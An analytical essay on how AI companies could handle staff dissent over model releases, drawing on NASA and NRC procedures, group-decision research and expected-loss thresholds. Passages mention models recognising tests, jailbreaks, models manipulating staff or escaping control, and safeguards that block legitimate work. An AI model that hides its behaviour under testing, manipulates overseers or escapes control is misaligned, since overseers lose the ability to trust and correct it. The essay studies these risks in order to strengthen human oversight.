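NASA reformed its process after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. NASA (2013) traces both the protection of dissenting opinions and the creation of a "technical authority" to the accident board's findings. Technical authority is a second chain of command, in which specialists in engineering, safety and medicine report up to NASA's Administrator separately from the managers who run a programme (NASA, *Technical Authority FAQs*). When these specialists give a direction about one of their own requirements, it binds the programme (NASA, *Waiver FAQs*). The programme's manager may accept the direction or ask for a review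 higher up, but cannot overrule it.

A dissent goes through these steps:

1. A member of a team disagrees with a decision and discusses it with the manager. NASA's rules leave three options: agree, disagree but support the decision, or dissent formally. The chief engineer and the safety chief took roughly the middle course before a shuttle launch in 2006.
2. To dissent formally, the person needs a sound rationale, must judge the matter important enough for higher management, and must specifically ask for the dissent to go on record and be resolved. In NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, "The other alternative is better" does not qualify.
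3. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.
4. They take the matter to the next level in each chain of command. If the people there cannot agree either, it rises again, if necessary as far as the Administrator.

At NASA, the technical authorities are responsible for guiding a dissent through the process (*Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, 2023), so the dissenter does not depend on the manager whose decision is in dispute.

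Requiring people to ask specifically for a formal dissent means managers don't have to treat every grumble as an appeal. But someone who voices a grave worry in a meeting without knowing the procedure hasn't filed a dissent. A chair can prevent this by asking, before closing the discussion, whether anyone wants to record one. This takes a minute, but it pressures junior staff to answer in front of the group, so the chair should also accept answers in writing for a day or so afterwards.

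An AI company that copied this structure would have to decide where its two chains of command meet. At NASA they meet at the Administrator, who also answers for the launch schedule. The equivalent in a company is the chief executive, who answers for revenue. The company could avoid this conflict by ending the technical chain at a board committee, provided some of its members can follow a technical dispute.

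### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two channels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power, has one procedure for drafts and another for settled positions. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur, meaning to sign it off. The directive from the NRC (2020) sets out what follows:

1. The employee, who must have written, contributed to or reviewed the draft or be on the list of people signing it off, tells their supervisor and the official who will issue it. The two sides should normally have tried to settle the matter informally first.
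2. The employee fills in a form with the reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and some alternatives, normally within five business days.
3. The supervisor reads and signs the form, and adds comments if the employee wants a written evaluation.
4. A coordinator drafts a summary of the issues, and the employee corrects it until both agree on it.
5. The coordinator writes the evaluation and sends the whole package to everyone on the sign-off list. People who have already agreed to the draft may withdraw their agreement.
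6. A senior manager above the issuing official approves the evaluation, and only then does the official normally issue the document.

An agreed summary stops managers from answering a weaker objection than the one the employee made. The last step matters even more, because the document is held by default, so the objector does not have to persuade anyone to delay it. In rare circumstances the issuing official can sign early, but must first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement. Supervisors must not hold the objector responsible for the delay.

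Once the agency has settled its position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion under a later directive from the NRC (2023). A panel, normally of three people, reviews it. One member should come from a list that the objector may supply, the chair normally comes from another office, and no member should have authority over the objector. The panel has to disregard the objector's qualifications and possible motives. Its report is not binding, and the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. An employee who wants somebody less involved to decide has to appeal, but contractors can't appeal.

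The agency's goals for each step add up to about six months:

| Step | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it quickly | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel reports | 75 |
| Office head decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |
| Appeal, if there is one | 77 more |

This timetable is too slow for an AI company deciding on a release. OpenAI had planned its two Astra releases for consecutive months, so a ruling after 135 business days would have come far too late. Senior NRC officials can act at once on a submission of immediate safety significance, but the procedure is better suited to standing policies, such as the threshold at which a company must test a model more deeply. Non-concurrence works better for a go/no-go decision because it delays the decision until someone answers the objection.

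Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who want to remain unnamed can file a differing opinion through a surrogate, a manager who submits it and relays messages. This protects anonymity less well in a small team, where colleagues can often guess from the technical detail who raised the objection.

### How often people use these channels, and what happens to them

An NRC chart for 2007 to 2019 shows no more than about 25 non-concurrences a year. Staff file fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions a year, according to Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. Low numbers could mean that staff settle most disputes informally or that they are afraid to file. For this reason, Harrison (2018), in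 *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, rejects the number of filings as a measure of effectiveness. The review also found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the drug reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration measure their own programmes only through staff surveys. Anyone designing a new channel therefore has no success rate to copy.

The evidence on retaliation is better, though still thin. The NRC studied the problem itself and released a redacted version of the study with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Its staff concluded that fear of reprisal may keep employees quiet, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. Lochbaum, who had requested the study, drew a harsher conclusion from these figures in it, which come from a 2015 survey:

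- 64% of employees believed that the truth could go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.
- 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.
- 20% had heard of somebody in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

The study also found that five reports of reprisal may have occurred in three years. Lochbaum emphasizes a separate survey of people who had filed differing opinions, in which every answer in 2016 reported negative consequences, but he acknowledges that one person may have given all of those answers. The survey of the whole workforce is stronger evidence, since such surveys typically drew responses from nearly 80% of staff. About a third of them did not feel safe, even though the agency had written procedures and an explicit ban on reprisals. An AI company should not expect a similar ban to work much better on its own.

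Formal channels also take up a lot of experts' time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the agency keep scaling its responses to each issue's safety significance. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed, but they opposed making objections harder to file. For an AI company, this would mean accepting every objection, then answering minor ones briefly in writing and convening a panel for grave ones.

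### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company carries it out, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to track and investigate these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer needs to know what the group recommended to object to it usefully.

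However, the right is narrower than the NRC's. An employee who thinks a release complies with the framework but is still too dangerous is not obviously reporting a "violation". The framework also does not require a release to wait until someone answers the concern. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly focused on compliance. Staff could anonymously report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board.

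Employees also have reason to worry about the consequences of objecting. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from these terms.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, goes much further. She considers a project in which the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence under its own control, and she wants its dissent channel to resolve disputes instead of only reporting them to the leadership. She also proposes that any member of staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger should be able to halt a training run, in this way:

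1. The employee tells a designated contact, a senior person on rotation, who carries out the halt. That contact stays away from the model while on duty, in case the model has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the employee justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
3. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes within several more hours to the board and a senior government official.
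4. If nobody has resolved the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord that stops production. A stopped car factory is safe, and so is a stopped training run, which can restart from a saved copy. The comparison is weaker for a model that customers already depend on, because switching it off may itself cause harm.

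People may pull the cord too often. Suppose a company gives 1,000 employees this power, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it wrongly in any month. The company should expect about one false stop a month. It would lose 12 hours a year if each stop lasted an hour, but 36 days if each lasted three days because a board had to meet before work could resume. The length of the first halt therefore matters more than the number of people who can call it, and the proposal's rule that longer halts need more senior sign-off is a sensible way to limit the time lost.

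An employee could still use short halts for sabotage by calling them repeatedly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting staff request a pause that compliance or risk monitors must review quickly, but this would be too slow if a dangerous model could escape within minutes. A company could instead refuse a second halt on the same grounds unless the employee has significant new information, as the NRC does with repeated differing opinions. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, so if an employee had noticed it and had the power to call a halt, even one called several hours late could have limited the damage.

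### Legal protection under SB 53

California's SB 53 also legally protects some of these employees. Since January 2026, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

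Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and pass reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly summary will keep directors informed about the company's habits, but it will often arrive after the release that somebody was worried about.

SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem, or an outside contractor, may have to rely on more general laws. The act also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Its use of the word "specific" may be a further obstacle. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that similar wording in federal law is difficult to satisfy because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance. She favours protecting anyone who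 reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Until the law changes, a written objection that names the harm and includes the evidence is useful to the committee and also helps the employee show reasonable cause.

### Why groups miss what one member knows

An objector who sits on the oversight body may still fail to get the crucial fact discussed. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this problem in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with twice as many good points as either rival. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, the researchers gave everyone A's bad points but divided A's good points among the members, so that each saw only a few. These groups still had all the information between them, but only 24% chose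 A when most members initially leaned towards the same rival, and 12% when they were split between the two rivals.

Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen. In a simple model that Stasser and Titus later used, each member mentions any given fact they know with the same probability, say 30%. A fact that only one person knows then comes up 30% of the time. For a fact that all four know, the figure is

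1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

and on a committee of ten it would be about 97%. Shared facts also gain credibility each time somebody repeats them.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more facts that all members knew than facts that only one member knew. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information, but they did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew.

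A body can have every member send in a written view before the discussion, listing the evidence behind it and marking anything that others may not have seen. The chair circulates the views together and starts the discussion with the marked evidence. This takes each member a few hours, and members may become harder to persuade once they have committed to a view in writing. Company lawyers may also dislike the practice, because a court can order the company to hand over the documents.

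Disagreement itself seems to improve group decisions. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. The information was again divided so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite almost never found the right candidate. Groups that started out divided did significantly better, even when every member's favourite was wrong, and better still when one member already preferred the right candidate. An objector can therefore improve a decision even when mistaken, because the others have to go back to the evidence to answer the objection.

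Appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority, is a less effective way to get this benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this in 2002 with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' tendency to look only for information that supported their preference. An oversight body should therefore invite the employee who objects to speak, instead of asking a member to represent the doubts. The meeting will take longer and may be less pleasant. Speaking also exposes the employee, which is a reason to keep the surrogate available.

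It is uncertain how far these results apply to a board. Most laboratory groups consist of strangers who meet once, with little at stake and no boss present. The experimenters also design the task so that pooling the facts reveals a correct answer. Directors can adjourn, order another test or telephone the engineer, which should make them better at finding a missing fact. But they also have careers, friendships and money at stake, which could make them less likely to mention it. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, or how often a real safety dispute depends on a fact that only one person knows. Pooling information will not settle the many disputes in which everyone has seen the same test results but disagrees about what they mean.

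### Who votes first

Seeing how others vote can influence a member's own vote, just as hearing their opinions can. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs, and it usually follows their advice. Until 2007 panel members voted aloud in turn, so later voters knew what earlier ones had chosen. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, partly out of concern that members were following each other. After the result appears, each member now states their vote and the reasons for it.

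Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa reported in a 2015 book chapter that unanimous votes became less common after this change. In *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used a statistical model in which each expert weighs their own reading of the evidence against the votes already cast. They concluded that a substantial share of panel members had been willing to follow earlier votes. Neither study is a controlled experiment. The drugs under review differed from year to year, and Congress tightened the rules on panel members' conflicts of interest at about the same time, which could also have changed how they voted. The panels are still much closer to an AI oversight body than groups of students are, because their members are experts advising on real products with incomplete evidence.

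Voting in turn could make a panel more likely to approve an unsafe system. Suppose nine members are considering such a system, and each, judging alone, would recognise the danger 70% of the time. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they vote in turn, and anyone who sees one side two votes ahead joins it, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. In 9% of cases, the first two voters are both mistaken and the panel approves the system 9–0. An outsider would think that nine experts had each reached the same conclusion, although seven had only followed the first two.

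Voting simultaneously takes almost no effort, and it's hard to see why any oversight body would do otherwise. But a simultaneous vote comes too late if the chief executive has opened the discussion by recommending release. The most senior person should speak last, and any facts that only they know can go into the written material beforehand. This may frustrate members who want to know early what the company intends to do.

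A secret first vote, held before the discussion, goes further than the FDA's procedure. Three members who each believe they are the only objector may discover the other two and speak more freely. But if the count is 9–1, the lone objector may decide to keep quiet. In a small group, people can also often work out who voted which way, and secrecy lets members avoid answering for their judgement. The secret ballot should therefore only be a trial vote. After the discussion, members can vote again, simultaneously and under their own names, each with a written reason, so that anyone who changed sides has to explain what persuaded them.

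## Weighing the objection against the benefits

A committee member who puts the chance of serious harm at 3% and a colleague who puts it at 0.5% can reasonably vote for and against release, respectively, because their votes also depend on how bad they think the harm would be and how much they think people lose by waiting. If the committee only counts votes, it won't find out which of these judgments its members disagree about.

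### The stopping threshold

For this calculation, a system is unsafe if it would cause serious harm once it goes ahead, and p is the probability that it is unsafe. L is the loss when an unsafe system goes ahead, and C is the loss when the body holds back a safe one. Correct decisions incur no loss.

- Going ahead has an expected loss of p × L.
- Holding back has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C.

Holding back is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

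p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same rule for doctors in 1975 to work out how likely a disease must be before a risky treatment is worthwhile.

If L is 500 and C is 5, the threshold is 5/505, or 0.99%. The units can be lives or dollars, as long as both losses use the same one, because only the ratio matters:

| L divided by C | Stopping threshold |
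|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

A member who thinks the harm would be ten times as bad as the delay should release the system at a 3% chance of harm, while one who thinks it would be a thousand times as bad should stop the release at 0.5%. A chair should therefore ask members how likely they think the harm is and, separately, how bad they think it would be compared with the delay.

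It also matters whose losses go into the calculation. Most of the harm from an unsafe system falls on outsiders, while the company bears much of the cost of waiting. If the company counted only the tenth of the harm it would pay for, its L would be 50 and its threshold 9.1%, so it would release a system to which even the worried member assigns a 3% risk. Liability law narrows this gap by making companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI legislation to leave that liability intact. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that it is enough, because the incentives are still misaligned. A company also cannot pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns.

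### One member says 3%, four say 0.5%

Suppose a committee of five accepts L = 500 and C = 5. One member puts the probability of harm at 3%, and the other four put it at 0.5%. The decision depends on how the committee combines the numbers:

| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each member compares their own number with 0.99% and votes | 4 to 1 | Release |
| Average of the probabilities | 1.0% | Hold back, just |
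| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.72% | Release |

In the third method, the committee converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

The result of a vote doesn't depend on how worried each member is. It would still be 4 to 1 if the objector had said 60%. Counting votes equally is defensible if all five members have equally good evidence, and it stops anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating.

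Averaging makes sense when one of the five members is right and nobody knows which. Each estimate gets a one-in-five weight, so a single high estimate can raise the average considerably. This is useful when the objector may understand something the others have missed. But it comes close to giving every member a veto, since one estimate of 5% pushes the average over the threshold even if the other four are zero.

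Taking the geometric mean of the odds assumes that the five estimates are imperfect readings of the same evidence, and that overstating the odds sixfold is as likely as understating them sixfold. It suits members who have all read the same test report. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a method built on averaging log-odds beat several common alternatives, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. However, few of those events were as unlikely as the harms that an AI committee worries about. A single estimate of zero also makes the result zero, so the committee should not accept zero as an answer.

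None of these methods is right when members hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose all five started at 0.5% and only the objector has learned anything since, from logs that raise the probability of harm about sixfold. The best estimate is then the objector's 3%, because the other four members are still at the starting estimate. Suppose instead that all five started at 1%, four of them each ran a separate test that halved the odds, and the objector ran another that tripled them. Combining all five results gives about 0.19%, which is lower than any member's own estimate. Four estimates of 0.5% and one of 3% can therefore justify either a clear stop or a clear release, so the committee has to ask what each estimate is based on before combining them.

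The average of 1.0% is also too close to the threshold to base a decision on. If L were 490 instead of 500, the threshold would rise to 1.01% and the committee would release. Nobody can estimate the loss from a catastrophe that precisely, so the committee would do better to look for more evidence.

### When another test is worth the wait

A further test has value only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a test catches 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The committee would release the system if it passed and hold it back if it failed.

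| | Member at 3% | Members at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if they decide now | 4.85 (hold back) | 2.50 (release) |
| Expected loss if they test first | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| Value of the test | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Probability of harm after a pass | 0.68% | 0.11% |
| Probability of harm after a fail | 20% | 3.9% |

If each week of waiting reduces the benefit by 0.5, a two-week test reduces it by 1.0, which is less than the test is worth to any of the five. They disagree about the release, but they should all vote for the test. It would also end their dispute, because all five estimates would be below 0.99% after a pass and above it after a fail. If the test took four weeks, none of them should want it.

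A weaker test may be worthless even if it is quick. If it caught only 15% of unsafe systems, the four would still put the risk at 0.75% after a fail and would release anyway, while the objector would still put it at 2.8% after a pass. A strong test could become this weak if the model recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one precaution in OpenAI's September guidelines is to track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

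Irreversible steps call for more caution. Suppose a company offers a model only through its own servers and expects to notice trouble early enough to avoid four fifths of the harm. L falls from 500 to 100 and the threshold rises to 4.8%, so even the member at 3% should accept the release. If the company publishes the weights instead, L stays at 500, and the same member should object. Writing about the development of natural land in 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that an irreversible step has an extra drawback when a decision-maker may learn more later, because the new information comes too late to change the decision. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, if a patient dies before a treatment arrives or a company loses a lead it cannot regain.

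Delay can also be useful without a test, if people spend the time reducing the risk. An introduction to a series by the Institute for Progress mentions better security around biological laboratories and better alignment as possible benefits of slower AI development. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it wants to improve alignment and protect the model's weights better, and will wait longer if that work is not good enough by January. Linking the delay to unfinished work is better than choosing a date, because a company can let six weeks pass without learning anything.

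### What people lose while they wait

People outside the company also lose benefits when it holds back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still argues for slowing down.

Committees can easily overestimate C by treating delayed benefits as lost, or by ignoring the model that people already have. A company that gets a better coding assistant six weeks late loses only six weeks of use, although a patient who dies during a delay loses the whole benefit. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the base model for further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently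 Aligned*. The public therefore probably lost little from the cancellation, although OpenAI may have lost more.

Defensive uses are harder to value, because the same skill helps attackers and defenders. During its evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Delaying such a model leaves similar flaws unfixed for longer. But releasing it to everybody would also help attackers, who need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many. OpenAI chose to give advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later. A staged release can reduce the harm from both delay and misuse, because it gives defenders a head start and denies access to most attackers.

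Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might slow or stop such work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A committee that releases a system with strict safeguards should count these interruptions as small false stops and track how many people switch to a less protected model because of them.

### Who has to prove what

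When evidence is scarce, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In the committee's example, the threshold of 0.99% lies inside the plausible range of 0.5% to 3%, so neither side can prove its case. The system is held back if the managers must show that it is safe, and goes ahead if the objector must show that it is dangerous. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

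A developer usually shows that a system is safe by making a safety case, a practice taken from industries such as nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers a system safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so the risk need not be zero. Somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the stopping threshold can help with that decision.

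In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI puts the burden on developers by asking them for documentation before a run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover ways to avoid training bad behaviour into a model, keep the model contained and monitor it. Among other things, developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

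The burden of proof for deployment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on the model's capability. If a model reaches the High level, the Safety Advisory Group has to be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends release. Below that level, the group may recommend no further action if the automated tests have not crossed their warning thresholds. Someone who objects to a model below High therefore has to show that it is dangerous, or at least that the tests missed something. Such an objector has a good argument, because OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

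Astra's test results show how much the burden of proof matters. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI has to show that Astra is safe, it must explain what happens to the other 8.5%. It points to further layers, such as classifiers that detect misuse. If the objector has to show danger, the 8.5% proves little, because the objector must also show that somebody could use those answers to cause severe harm.

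There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the staff and the computing power, while an objector may have only a few days and a worry that is hard to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. L is also usually much larger than C. The main argument against this is that nobody can prove a complex system safe, so a body that demanded such proof would never approve anything. Testing alone would take about 300 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.99%, and a company cannot release the same model 300 times.

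A written case can also be falsely reassuring. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". Mowshowitz worries similarly about AI companies' risk reports, which he finds useful when a company is sincere but easy to game when it is not. An independent audit helps with this only if the auditor can reject the report.

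The body could split the burden of proof. The objector would have to describe a specific way that harm could happen and give enough evidence to suggest that its probability could exceed the threshold. The managers would then have to provide evidence that it doesn't. Vague worries would not stop a release, and nobody outside the project would have to prove in advance that a disaster would happen. The body could ask more of the objector when a step is small and reversible, and it could require a full safety case before a developer publishes a model's weights, even if nobody objected.

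### "If we stop, someone else will go ahead"

The executives in *AI 2027* oppose a slowdown on these grounds. The argument affects both losses in the threshold. If a rival will release a similar system anyway, holding back prevents only part of the harm, so L falls. If the rival is also less careful, holding back gives that rival more customers and influence, so C rises. Suppose the committee believes that 60% of the harm would happen anyway and that losing the lead would double the loss from waiting. L is now 200, C is 10, and the threshold is 4.8%. The member at 3% should then vote for release, although the committee has only made two guesses about a rival and learned nothing new about the system.

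OpenAI's Preparedness Framework limits this kind of reasoning in a clause on marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, so a fear of what a rival might do is not enough. Three further conditions apply:

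- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The logic is sound for some kinds of misuse. If an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding it does little good. The logic is much weaker when the model itself might cause the harm. Suppose a rival's model has a 2% chance of escaping control and the company's own has a 1% chance, independently. The chance of at least one escape is 2% if only the rival's model is released and 2.98% if both are, so the company's model adds almost its full 1%. Yet the clause applies to all the capability areas OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement, where loss of control is a central worry. An oversight body could restrict such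 a clause to misuse.

Requiring a company to stay more protective than its rival also sets a weak minimum, because if every company is only slightly more careful than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. Competition can also affect ordinary safeguard reviews under the framework, since the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. OpenAI does not promise a public acknowledgement in those reviews, so an objector should ask whether the group's conclusion depended on that baseline.

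In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this, since a company that stops while it is behind may have little effect on the total risk and lose its influence over the others. But when two companies are level, neither would pause under such a rule, even though that is when both are under the most pressure to cut corners.

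In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying near the front in more general terms. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, partly because job candidates tell rival firms why they turned them down. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place too, and that the trade-off is bad if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

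### Shared limits

If both rivals use the same argument, both go ahead and the total risk is higher than either wanted. An agreement they could trust would remove the argument. The committee could then reset L to 500 and C to 5, and the member whose estimate is 3% would again have good reason to object.

Both companies made proposals of this kind on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could change as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited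 the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. It had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

OpenAI's proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Infocom, a Greek technology site, cites TechCrunch's report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

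Amodei wants legislation. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how it would notice. Mynavi News describes Amodei's main proposals:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release.
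- The authorities could block training, internal use or release if tests and audits found an unacceptable risk to society.
- They could also block a model that did not meet the safety standard for its level of capability.
- A much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before developers used it to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait.

The second proposal puts the burden of proof on the authorities, who would need evidence of danger, while the third puts it on the developer, who would have to meet a standard. The third is more useful to an objector because the authorities could act before anyone had shown that the model would do harm.

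Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and when its training delay can end, and that outsiders never saw the original start date. The post accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival can't rely on a pause it can't check, so voluntary delays like this do little to weaken the argument from competition.

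A body that has to decide before any shared limit exists can still test that argument. Members who rely on it should name the rival, say what they expect it to release and when, and give their evidence. The body can then calculate the threshold with and without the rival. If only the calculation with the rival favours release, the body should record this and reconsider if the rival slows down. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and this might eventually give oversight bodies better information about competitors.

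### When the probabilities are guesses

The calculation so far assumes that the members' probability estimates are meaningful, which critics of expected-loss sums doubt for events that have never happened. If L were 500,000 instead of 500, the threshold would be about 0.001%, and nobody can tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.01%. For any system, the objector or the majority could then get the result they wanted by guessing a probability above or below the threshold, and the calculation would make that guess look like a measurement.

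A second objection is that small risks add up over repeated releases. A release with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe is below the 0.99% threshold, so the committee approves it. If it approves 100 such releases and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. People can recover from most losses, but the benefits of other releases cannot offset a loss that ends everything. The people who would be harmed also never agreed to accept the risk in exchange for the benefits.

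Fixed risk limits avoid some of these problems. A regulator or board sets a maximum risk in advance, and no benefit justifies exceeding it. Aviation regulators expect designers of large aircraft to show that any failure causing a crash would be extremely improbable, which usually means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that members of the public should not normally face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from an industrial activity. A cumulative limit would also deal with the 100 releases, because each release would use up part of a shared allowance.

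The strictest limit is a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under such a law, a committee would not weigh a banned system's benefits. It would still have to decide whether a system was too powerful to control, and its members could have the same disagreement over that question.

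Defenders of expected-loss sums can make a similar reply to numerical limits, since a committee that cannot estimate a risk cannot tell whether it is above the limit. Frontier AI lacks the long records of failures that aviation can draw on. Limiting something observable can avoid this problem. OpenAI, for example, now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and an inspector could check whether a model has such access without estimating any probability. But such a rule covers only the dangers its authors thought of. A limit may also block a system whose benefits would outweigh the harm, and companies may change a limit once it starts to cost them money. The body that sets the limit should therefore be separate from the one that decides on the release.

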